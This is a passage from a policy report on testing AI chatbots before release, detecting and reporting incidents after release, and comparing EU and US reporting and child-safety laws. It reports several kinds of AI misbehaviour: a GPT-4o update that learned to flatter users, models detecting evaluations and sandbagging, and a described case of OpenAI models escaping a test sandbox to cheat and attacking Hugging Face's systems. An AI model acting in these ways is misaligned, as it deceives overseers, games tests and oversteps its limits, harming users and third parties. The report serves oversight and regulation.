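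| Impact assessment | The list and a description of the tool and its data | A written judgement of each risk and its safeguards | Missing safeguards, needless data collection | How the model actually behaves |
| Benchmark tests | Fixed questions and a scoring rule | Scores | Frequent errors, changes between versions | Rare failures, anything the questions leave out |
| Red teaming | A working tool and people or programs trying to make it fail | Examples of failures | Jailbreaks, dangerous answers | How often ordinary users meet the failure |
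| Trials with users | A nearly finished tool and volunteers or a few customers | Ratings, usage data, decisions people made | Misunderstandings | Rare or slow harms, and harms people enjoy |
| Staged release | The finished tool and a growing group of customers | Complaints, logs, a decision to expand or stop | Problems that appear only in real use | Harms that nobody reports |

The first step, listing possible uses, limits all the others because a company rarely tests for a use it hasn't listed. Coglianese and Crum think developers can foresee a broad range of uses, though never all of them, and might use AI to forecast more. The pharmacy could have a model write a thousand questions customers might ask, then ask pharmacists and customers what is missing from the list. They might suggest questions from people who write in a second language or who ask on behalf of a confused parent.

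Benchmark tests are useful for comparing versions because they produce numbers, but they reveal little about rare failures. If a chatbot handles 1,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer, its true failure rate could still be 0.3 percent, since a chatbot that fails that often would pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a service with 500 million weekly users, 0.3 percent is 1.5 million people. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that developers observe only the abilities they test for, and that safety problems can go unnoticed in the same way.

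Red teamers look for failures more actively. But a tester who spends an afternoon trying to extract a recipe for poison is unlikely to find what goes wrong for a lonely customer who chats every night for months.

A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect. It works best if the company decides beforehand which results would stop the launch. Otherwise managers will have to decide when the product is already on sale and most customers seem happy.

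### Which steps the law requires

Under the GDPR, an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The pharmacy would probably need one because it would handle health data on a large scale. It would have to describe how it would use the data, explain why this is necessary, and assess the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remained, it would have to consult the data protection authority before starting. The assessment might reveal that the chatbot stores too much data, but probably not that it recommends the wrong dose. Some deployers of high-risk systems will also need a fundamental rights assessment.

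The AI Act has two further testing duties. *Article 9* (European Commission) requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute) requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and carry out adversarial tests, the Act's term for red teaming and similar attacks.

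The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these providers a detailed way to comply with Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate method. The experts who led the drafting said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

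The US standards institute, NIST, published a generative AI profile in 2024 that names twelve risks and suggests actions against them, including tests before release. American companies don't have to follow it, and Kolt classes the NIST framework it builds on as "soft law".

| Rule | Who must or may follow it | Main step before release | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations whose data use is likely to create a high risk | Data protection impact assessment | Yes |
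| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Risk assessment and tests against thresholds | From December 2027, or August 2028 inside regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced models | Model evaluation and adversarial tests | Since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice | The same providers, if they sign | Risk scenarios, open-ended tests, outside evaluators | No |
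| NIST profile | Any organisation | Suggested tests and consultation | No |

Neither testing duty in the AI Act covers a consumer chatbot that is not high-risk, although Article 55 may cover the model behind it. Even companies that want to follow a standard have little guidance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most standards for managing AI risk date from when AI systems were narrow and single-purpose, and that scientists have no stable consensus on how to manage the newer risks.

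### What a company should have foreseen

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of a system's intended use. They must then estimate the risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the European Commission's *Article 3* ties to human behaviour that a provider could expect. For example, even if a hiring assistant's instructions require recruiters to read every application, the provider should expect some to read only the top twenty.

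The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that foreseeable misuse should not oblige a provider to give the system specific additional training. This is a large concession for language models, since further training is one of the main ways to change what they do. A provider could use a filter or a different interface instead. A warning alone would be hard to defend, because Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

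Past incidents widen the range of risks that count as foreseeable. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate further risks that appear in monitoring data after release. The Code goes further, directing signatories to consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, which would include competitors' models. For example, after dozens of lawsuits over conversations that lasted weeks or months, the provider of a companion chatbot would struggle to argue that testing single answers was enough.

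But companies can learn only from incidents they hear about. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that mature high-risk industries systematically collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. If a pharmacist catches the chatbot's recommendation of a double dose in time, the next company to build such a chatbot will probably never hear about it.

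### How a flattering ChatGPT passed its tests

The ChatGPT update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a harm that tests missed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company regularly updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, by testing many small changes separately and combining them. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers and software scores them on several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

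The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 30 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and the training will favour flattery.

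The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, including tests of its behaviour. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and questions on subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems.

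Expert testers talk to each new OpenAI model before launch. Before one update, some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Test results and users' reactions were positive, so OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back the update. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

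The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account.

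More users in the A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what people liked and then tested whether people liked it, so the test had the same flaw as the training. In an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering answers more highly, which suggests the problem is general. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by something other than its popularity.

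OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. Most importantly, it said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Outsiders cannot easily check this last promise, because someone at OpenAI still has to decide whether the testers' concerns are serious enough to block a launch.

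The Code of Practice, which appeared three months later, might not have prevented the release. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's full risk process applies before a new model's release or a significant update, and OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle. The Code also names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, but ordinary flattery fits none of them well. A provider might still catch it under the Code's broader instructions, which mention public mental health and call for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

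### Good answers, poor decisions

A model that gives good answers may still not help the people who use it. Oxford researchers tested this in a randomised trial of 1,298 people in Britain, described in heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Each participant read one of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or chest pain during pregnancy. They had to say what might be wrong and whether to treat it at home, see a doctor, go to hospital or call an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use any other aid, such as an internet search.

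| Who assessed the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | About 43% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were therefore no better at deciding what to do, and were worse at working out what might be wrong. Based on the chat logs, there may be two reasons. Participants often left out important details, and the models' replies included a correct condition in only 65 to 73 percent of conversations. Participants also failed to adopt many of the correct suggestions they received.

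Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, objects that the comparison with models "alone" is somewhat misleading, since experts probably wrote the requests those models received. Her criticism of the headline gap is fair, but it doesn't apply to the comparison with the control group, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot. The participants also imagined their symptoms, and people who are really ill might describe theirs better or worse. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

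Scores on medical exam questions would not have predicted these results. In 26 of 30 comparisons, a model did better on the exam questions than people did with its help, and model scores above 80 percent sometimes corresponded to results below 20 percent among users. NIST had already warned in its 2024 profile that success on professional licensing exams doesn't guarantee reliability in the profession.

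Testing a model on its own therefore does not show what happens when people use it. The pharmacy would need to give its chatbot to ordinary customers and record what they decide, ideally comparing them with a group that does not have it. If customers do not mention their other medicines, the company could make the chatbot ask about them, but it would need another trial to find out whether this improves their decisions. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to test them on people in real conditions before sale, subject to safeguards such as informed consent.

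Such trials are slow and expensive, so testers have tried to combine them with cheaper methods. In its ARIA 0.1 pilot, NIST (2025) combined model testing, red teaming and field testing, and collected experts' judgements and users' impressions. The pilot showed that one evaluation can combine these methods, but it did not establish that the results predict harm after release.

### Simulated users and long conversations

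Companies can use simulated users as a cheaper substitute for a human trial. A tester instructs one model to play, for example, a man who suspects his colleagues of spying on him, and has it exchange 200 messages with the chatbot. Another model then checks the conversation for the point where the chatbot starts to agree with him. A company can run thousands of these conversations overnight without exposing anybody to harm. They can reveal faults that build up slowly and that tests of single answers miss.

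Long conversations are harder to test because each answer changes what follows, so testers can only sample a few of the possible paths. They also take more computing power than single questions. A company can reduce this somewhat by starting from a saved conversation and testing only the next few answers at messages 5, 50 and 200. But this test shows how the new model continues a conversation that an older model shaped, which may differ from one the new model would have produced itself.

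A model playing a patient also tends to write clear, complete messages, while the people in the Oxford trial left out information and overlooked good advice. The Oxford researchers concluded that companies should test medical chatbots with real users, not only with exam questions or simulated conversations. The model that grades the conversations may also give a sycophantic chatbot high marks if it has learned to reward flattery, so people need to check a sample of its grades.

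### What outside evaluators add

A company's own testers may share its assumptions, and they work for managers who want to launch. The Code therefore requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators as well, with some exceptions. A provider doesn't need them for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. It is also exempt if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty.

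The evaluators must be independent of the provider, financially and otherwise. They should get enough time and computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most risks and methods. That may be enough time to test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it is too short to observe users becoming dependent on a model over several months.

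*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62 to 87 percent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would effectively reduce the risk. Nearly all thought such audits were technically feasible. This agreement is broad, but it reflects what experts expect rather than what audits have achieved. Outside evaluators also tend to find what they are asked to look for. They would have helped OpenAI in April 2025 only if they had been asked to examine how the model normally talked to users.

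### When a model recognises a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does with real users. But a model may recognise a test from artificial wording, invented names or an unusually neat problem. Developers have seen models write in their reasoning that a conversation looks like a test. If a model then behaves more carefully than usual, the results will make it look more careful than it is in normal use.

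Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and never gives dangerous answers in those, but gives them in 2 percent of all other conversations. It would give about two dangerous answers in 1,000 tests, compared with about twenty in 1,000 real conversations. Running more tests of the same kind would make testers more confident in this underestimate without correcting it.

The Code treats it as a form of deception when a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, for example by hiding a dangerous ability. It requires signatories to minimise this risk and to ensure that test results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. One way they can show this is by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Their tests must also match the expected conditions of use, including the other software the model will work with. These steps should make tests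 harder to recognise, but testers can't be sure they have removed every clue, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

A provider can get some independent evidence from a staged release by comparing the failure rate among the first users with the rate in its tests. If dangerous answers are ten times as common in real use, the tests were a poor guide, whether because the model detected that it was being tested or because the testers asked the wrong questions.

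## How is harm found once a tool is in use, and when must it be reported?

A provider can compare its tests with real use only if it learns what goes wrong after release. Its own software flags some harms, and it hears of others through complaints, news reports or lawsuits. Several new laws require some providers to report the most serious harms to the authorities, but most of these laws would not require a report if a user died after months of conversation with a general-purpose chatbot.

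### Who notices what

Providers usually start with classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories such as "possible self-harm". Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers. Fast classifiers check messages and answers during the conversation, slower ones examine flagged conversations more thoroughly, and others periodically search stored logs for failures the fast ones missed. Classifiers mostly find dangers that someone has already defined, so providers also depend on other channels.

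| Channel | Harms it reveals well | Harms it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic classifiers | Known dangers visible in the text, such as suicidal statements | New kinds of harm; anything that happens after the chat |
| Bulk analysis of conversations | Patterns shared by many users | Rare harms, one person's slow decline |
| User complaints | Wrong answers, lost money, sudden changes in behaviour | Harms that users enjoy or don't recognise |
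| Deployers' reports | What happened to the customer, patient or applicant | Faults that show only across many deployers |
| Outside researchers | Bias, manipulation, security flaws | Most of what happens in private conversations |
| Journalists | Striking individual cases | Small harms to many people |
| Lawsuits | Serious injuries, often with full transcripts | Losses too small or too hard to prove |
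| Public incident databases | The same failure at several companies | Anything nobody has made public |

Complaints about a product often don't reach the company that made it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which 81 percent of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer, and 10 percent told a government agency. If people treat chatbots the same way, most complaints about bad answers will go to the business that offers the chatbot, far fewer to the model's developer, and fewer still to the regulator.

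Sidhu and colleagues also compared the published safety frameworks of eleven AI developers. Only six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and only Microsoft and NVIDIA described ways of tracing what happens to their models' output in other companies' products. The companies may do more than they publish. But a developer that offers no obvious place to complain will learn of many harms late or through legal claims.

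People also catch many faults that automatic monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and others in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Those were operational faults, which often leave a clear technical trace, such as a slow or failed response. A flattering answer leaves no such trace, so monitors probably miss a larger share of the harms that matter to regulators.

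### Monitoring and privacy

Providers would find more harm if their staff read every conversation, but this would invade users' privacy, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and crimes. One compromise is to analyse conversations in bulk, as in Clio, a method Anthropic described in 2024. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see a description of a group only if it contains enough different users. This could reveal uses that no tester had listed, such as thousands of people asking an office assistant whether to leave their spouse.

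The minimum group size protects users but hides rare harms. If staff see only groups of at least 1,000 users, they will miss a delusion that the tool has encouraged in 300. A provider may therefore want a trained person to read the conversation itself when there are signs of serious harm. But on a service with 100 million conversations a day, a classifier that flags one in 10,000 would give staff 10,000 to read every day, many from users in no danger.

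Removing names does not fully protect privacy, because the remaining details can sometimes identify a user. Investigators also need details that privacy rules encourage companies to delete, such as earlier messages, stored memories and the model version. Sidhu and colleagues accept that a provider cannot both keep complete records and minimize the data it holds. A reasonable compromise would be to delete ordinary conversations quickly but preserve everything relevant as soon as someone reports a harm. This would fail for people who report late, such as parents who find a child's conversations months after the child's death.

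### The study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often companies find their own failures. They started with the 1,365 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from all kinds of AI. They kept the 480 from 2020 to 2026 that concerned how companies oversee their systems after release, excluding deliberate misuse, pure misinformation, scams and copyright disputes.

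A program then searched the reports on each incident for keywords related to duties in the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and NIST's voluntary framework. Words about monitoring, for example, counted as evidence of post-market monitoring, in which a provider systematically collects evidence on how its tool behaves after release. Article 72 of the AI Act requires this monitoring for high-risk systems.

| Finding | Share of incidents |
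|---|---|
| The company's own monitoring found the incident | 24 of 480 (5%) |
| No visible evidence of the monitoring in Article 72 | 77.1% |
| No visible evidence of a serious-incident report | 82.9% of those where the duty would be relevant |
| The company recalled, suspended or removed the system | 57.5% |
| Visible evidence of a data protection impact assessment | 0.4% |

Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought the other 456 incidents to light. Most of the recalls and suspensions came only after harm had occurred. Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial evidence of Article 72 monitoring in 87.5 percent of the incidents that companies detected themselves, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. They conclude that internal monitoring may be the most effective single measure a company can take.

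That comparison is partly circular. The program used the way an incident came to light as one of its signs of monitoring, so incidents that companies found themselves were likely to count as monitored. The group is also small, with 24 incidents, so the 87.5 percent represents 21. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably omits many incidents that companies found and fixed quietly. The 5 percent is therefore a share of the failures that became public, and companies almost certainly catch a higher share of all failures.

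The 77.1 percent figure, which Mumtaz and colleagues call "non-compliance", needs even more caution. Newspaper articles about chatbots rarely describe the provider's monitoring, so a keyword may be missing only because the journalist didn't ask. No company could have broken Article 72 in these cases, because it did not apply to any company before August 2026 and covers only high-risk systems on the EU market. The figure shows that the public usually cannot tell whether a company was monitoring its tool. The study also gives good reason to protect the work of outsiders, since most of these 480 incidents might never have become public without them.

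### What counts as an incident

If the pharmacy's chatbot recommends a double dose and the customer ends up in hospital, this is an incident. If a pharmacist notices the error in time, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If no customer has yet asked the question that triggers the fault, safety experts call the fault a hazard.

The organisations that collect and regulate incidents count different parts of this sequence. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and "near harm". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for actual harm. The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment.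 The pharmacist's near miss would qualify for the AI Incident Database, but it would not be an incident under the OECD's definition or a serious incident under the AI Act.

Counting incidents is also difficult. In April 2025, an OpenAI update that made its model flatter users reached hundreds of millions of people within a day. It could count as one incident, because it had one cause, or as many, because it affected each user differently. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an open question, and the answer affects every statistic about whether incidents are becoming more common.

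### Four reporting duties and one death

Suppose a man talks to a general chatbot every night for three months. It increasingly agrees with him that his life is pointless, and he dies by suicide. His sister finds the conversations in May and writes to the provider. The table shows whether the provider would have to tell an authority under the main reporting laws in the EU, California and New York. The deadlines generally run from when the company learns of the incident, so the months before the sister's letter would not count toward them.

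| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Is a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
| AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Yes, if the model is covered and the provider suspects a link |
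| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | No |

The New York deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The European Union's *Article 73* would require the fullest response. The provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system caused a death, though its first report may be incomplete. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, and they have seven days to act once informed. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and a general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because people confide in it.

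The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "serious harm" fairly broadly for the systems that the duty covers. It includes psychological disease that stops someone from functioning day to day, and indirect harm, such as when a doctor relies on an AI system's wrong analysis and gives a patient the wrong treatment. A recruitment tool that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity would also count, as a breach of fundamental rights. The provider of a biased hiring tool might therefore have to file a report, while the provider of the man's chatbot would not.

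It is unclear whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring and reporting duties as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and these two duties are in a different chapter. But one of the postponed sections defines which systems are high-risk. Tools already on sale may also stay exempt after the new dates. A provider could plausibly argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027 at the earliest.

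Of the four rules, only Article 55 might lead to a report of the man's death. It uses the same definition of a serious incident and applies to the model, so it doesn't matter that the chatbot is not high-risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out what a signatory of the Code of Practice must send the Commission's AI Office. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the provider's response. Updates follow every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the provider resolves the incident, and adds an analysis of the cause and any related patterns, including data on near misses.

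Even here, the man's death might go unreported for several reasons. A companion app may run on a smaller model that Article 55 doesn't cover. If it runs on another company's advanced model, the duty falls on that company, which may not hear of the death because the sister will probably write to the app's maker. The duty also applies only if the provider suspects a causal link. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 treats a system as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. OpenAI denies such a link in the Raine case, pointing to the boy's earlier suicidal thoughts. A provider that sincerely takes the same view of the man's death might conclude that it has nothing to report.

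California's SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury resulting from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The second is death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

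A chatbot that agrees with a despairing man fits none of these categories. Even sixty such deaths would probably not qualify, because California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one arising from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. New York adopted the same definition, so its shorter reporting deadline would make no difference in such cases. From 2027, California's separate law on companion chatbots will require yearly figures on crisis referrals, but not on deaths.

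### OpenAI, Hugging Face and the meaning of "property"

The first large test of these laws involved a cyberattack. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems within hours. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to KQED. The models had escaped the closed environment of an internal cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reports that they were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

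OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, but it is doubtful that the AI Act required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, examines the four results that make an incident serious. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The fourth result, "serious harm to property", seems to cover only physical objects.

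The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems treats damage to property as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and mentions repair costs above 5 percent of the purchase price. This test works for a burnt machine but poorly for a break-in to a company's computer systems, because the company can lose control of its data while its servers still work.

According to LawAI, the Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines on general-purpose models count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets the five-day deadline for reporting them. One of the guidelines' examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, from which LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This is sensible because the reporting duty is meant to alert regulators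 to dangerous models. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and a provider with a reason to stay silent could rely on the wording of the Act to avoid reporting.

A second doubt is whether the Act covers the internal model mainly responsible for the attack. The Act certainly covers models on the EU market, but OpenAI did not intend to release this one. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI thinks that Sol brought the incident within the Act and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. If only the internal model had escaped, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

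Other incidents suggest that this uncertainty matters in practice. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of free software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

The attack seems to have fallen outside California's SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that it triggered no duty under the law, while LawAI says whether it did is "far from clear". Most of the law's categories don't apply because the attack caused no known injury, and it began in a test. A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident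 involving an AI company reportable". The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators, who had agreed, in return for access, not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

The governor has since ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers such escapes, and OpenAI itself now wants a stricter law. LawAI proposes that developers report certain events even if no one is harmed, including a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack and the theft of unreleased weights. These are easier to recognise than "materially increased catastrophic risk", which no developer can judge with confidence. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including internal ones and those still in training. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could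 not avoid reporting them by failing to look.

LawAI also wants the state to be able to demand records and testimony, have outside experts examine the systems, and warn other developers about a shared weakness. Under the current statute, as published by Counsel Stack, the public receives only a yearly summary of the reports, which must leave out trade secrets and anything that could endanger security. For the EU, LawAI suggests the AI Office clarify the definition and promise lenient treatment to providers that report everything.

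The man's death would still not clearly require a report under the California proposal. A single death would be reportable only in connection with dangers such as weapons, autonomous crime, loss of control or automated AI research. The proposal also covers incidents that the developer itself considers important for public health or safety. Lawmakers who want to know about deaths like his would have to add them explicitly, for example by requiring a report whenever a developer learns that someone died by suicide after discussing suicide with its chatbot. The report would be required whether or not the chatbot caused the death, and a regulator could examine causation later across many cases.

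### What aviation and medicine do with near misses

Regulators in other industries learn much of what they know from events in which nobody got hurt. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while 82 percent caused none. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every event that causes harm. Nobody has established such a ratio for chatbots. If it were similar, a pharmacy's chatbot that injured one customer a year would also have up to 300 near misses, each a chance to find the fault before someone was hurt.

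The best-known system for collecting reports of near misses is American aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to use it to describe their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration has NASA run the system because NASA cannot punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports and issues warnings about hazards. With some exceptions, the aviation authority may not use a report to penalise the person who sent it. The system has received more than two million reports, some with information that no other source had.

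Medicine combines voluntary and mandatory reporting. American hospitals must report the most serious incidents to state agencies, and makers of medical devices must report malfunctions to the FDA. By one estimate, manufacturers were required to file 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's central database. Without these requirements, the FDA would presumably receive far fewer reports from manufacturers, who know the devices best.

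No law discussed here requires an AI company to file a report about an ordinary near miss alone. Reports under the Code of Practice include near misses only as background to a serious incident.

### Should the law protect those who report?

The main argument for protection is that people otherwise stay silent. Wei and Heim write that fear of identification and reprisals is a main reason individuals do not report incidents, and that it also skews which kinds they do report. An engineer who notices that a chatbot almost encouraged a suicide has little to gain by telling an authority that could fine the engineer's employer. After a near miss, protection also does little harm to victims, because nobody has suffered an injury that deserves compensation.

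But protection may not be enough to make companies take part. America's railways copied the aviation system, again with NASA in charge, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers may resemble railways more than airlines. They compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share details of their models, and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the other aviation programmes. Anonymous reports are also harder to investigate, because nobody can ask the sender questions.

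Fear of the consequences can discourage companies from reporting harm, but it can also lead them to prevent it. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Under these laws, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies improved their security. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief also took the key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13 percent. Broad immunity could weaken the incentive to prevent harm, and a vague definition of what must be reported would still let companies avoid reporting.

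Wei and Heim conclude that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, and that governments may need two. For chatbots, companies would report near misses confidentially to a body that cannot impose fines, and would be required to report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator that can. They would have to know in advance where to report each kind of event, which is another reason to define reporting triggers by what happened rather than by a judgement about its cause.

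The EU offers weaker protection to providers that report serious incidents. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. This protection does not stop the AI Office from investigating or a bereaved family from suing. Any stronger protection should cover the report but leave the evidence available, because the man's sister would need the conversations to prove her case whatever the provider had told the regulator.

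## How can a mitigation duty be written, and what does compliance involve?

A mitigation duty requires a company to reduce a risk before harm occurs, whereas regulators learn of a harm from an incident report only afterward. Small differences in how the duty is worded can change what the company has to build. In 2026, New York, California and Connecticut passed laws to protect children from chatbots that act like a friend. Under New York's law, a homework assistant may not use what a child said yesterday about her nut allergy to warn her today. California's law allows such a warning, and Connecticut's rules on companion chatbots don't mention memory.

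### The six parts of a duty

A mitigation duty sets out whom it covers, what triggers it, how careful the company must be (the "standard of care"), what the company must do, how it proves it complied, and what happens if it didn't. The table compares the three laws on these points, based on the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the California text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

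| Part | New York | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Providers of almost any conversational AI tool | Providers of companion chatbots | Providers of human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship |
| Trigger | The user is a minor, or the provider has not checked their age | A new or substantially changed chatbot; a user who is a child or of unknown age | The provider knows or has reason to believe that the user is under 18 |
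| Standard of care | None; the listed features are unlawful | Reasonable measures | Measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" |
| Required action | Leave out twelve features | Assess and reduce risks, set limits on use, run a crisis protocol | Prevent seven kinds of behaviour, give parents controls |
| Proof | Age checks | Written risk assessment, public safety policy, independent audits | Published crisis protocol |
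| Penalty | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one; harmed children can sue | Penalties for unfair trade practices; only the attorney general can sue |

The New York and Connecticut rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and most of California's on 1 July. California's law removes SB 243's duties toward known minors, such as the reminder to take a break every three hours. The law does not delay this change, and most California laws take effect in January, so children there may have weaker protection until July.

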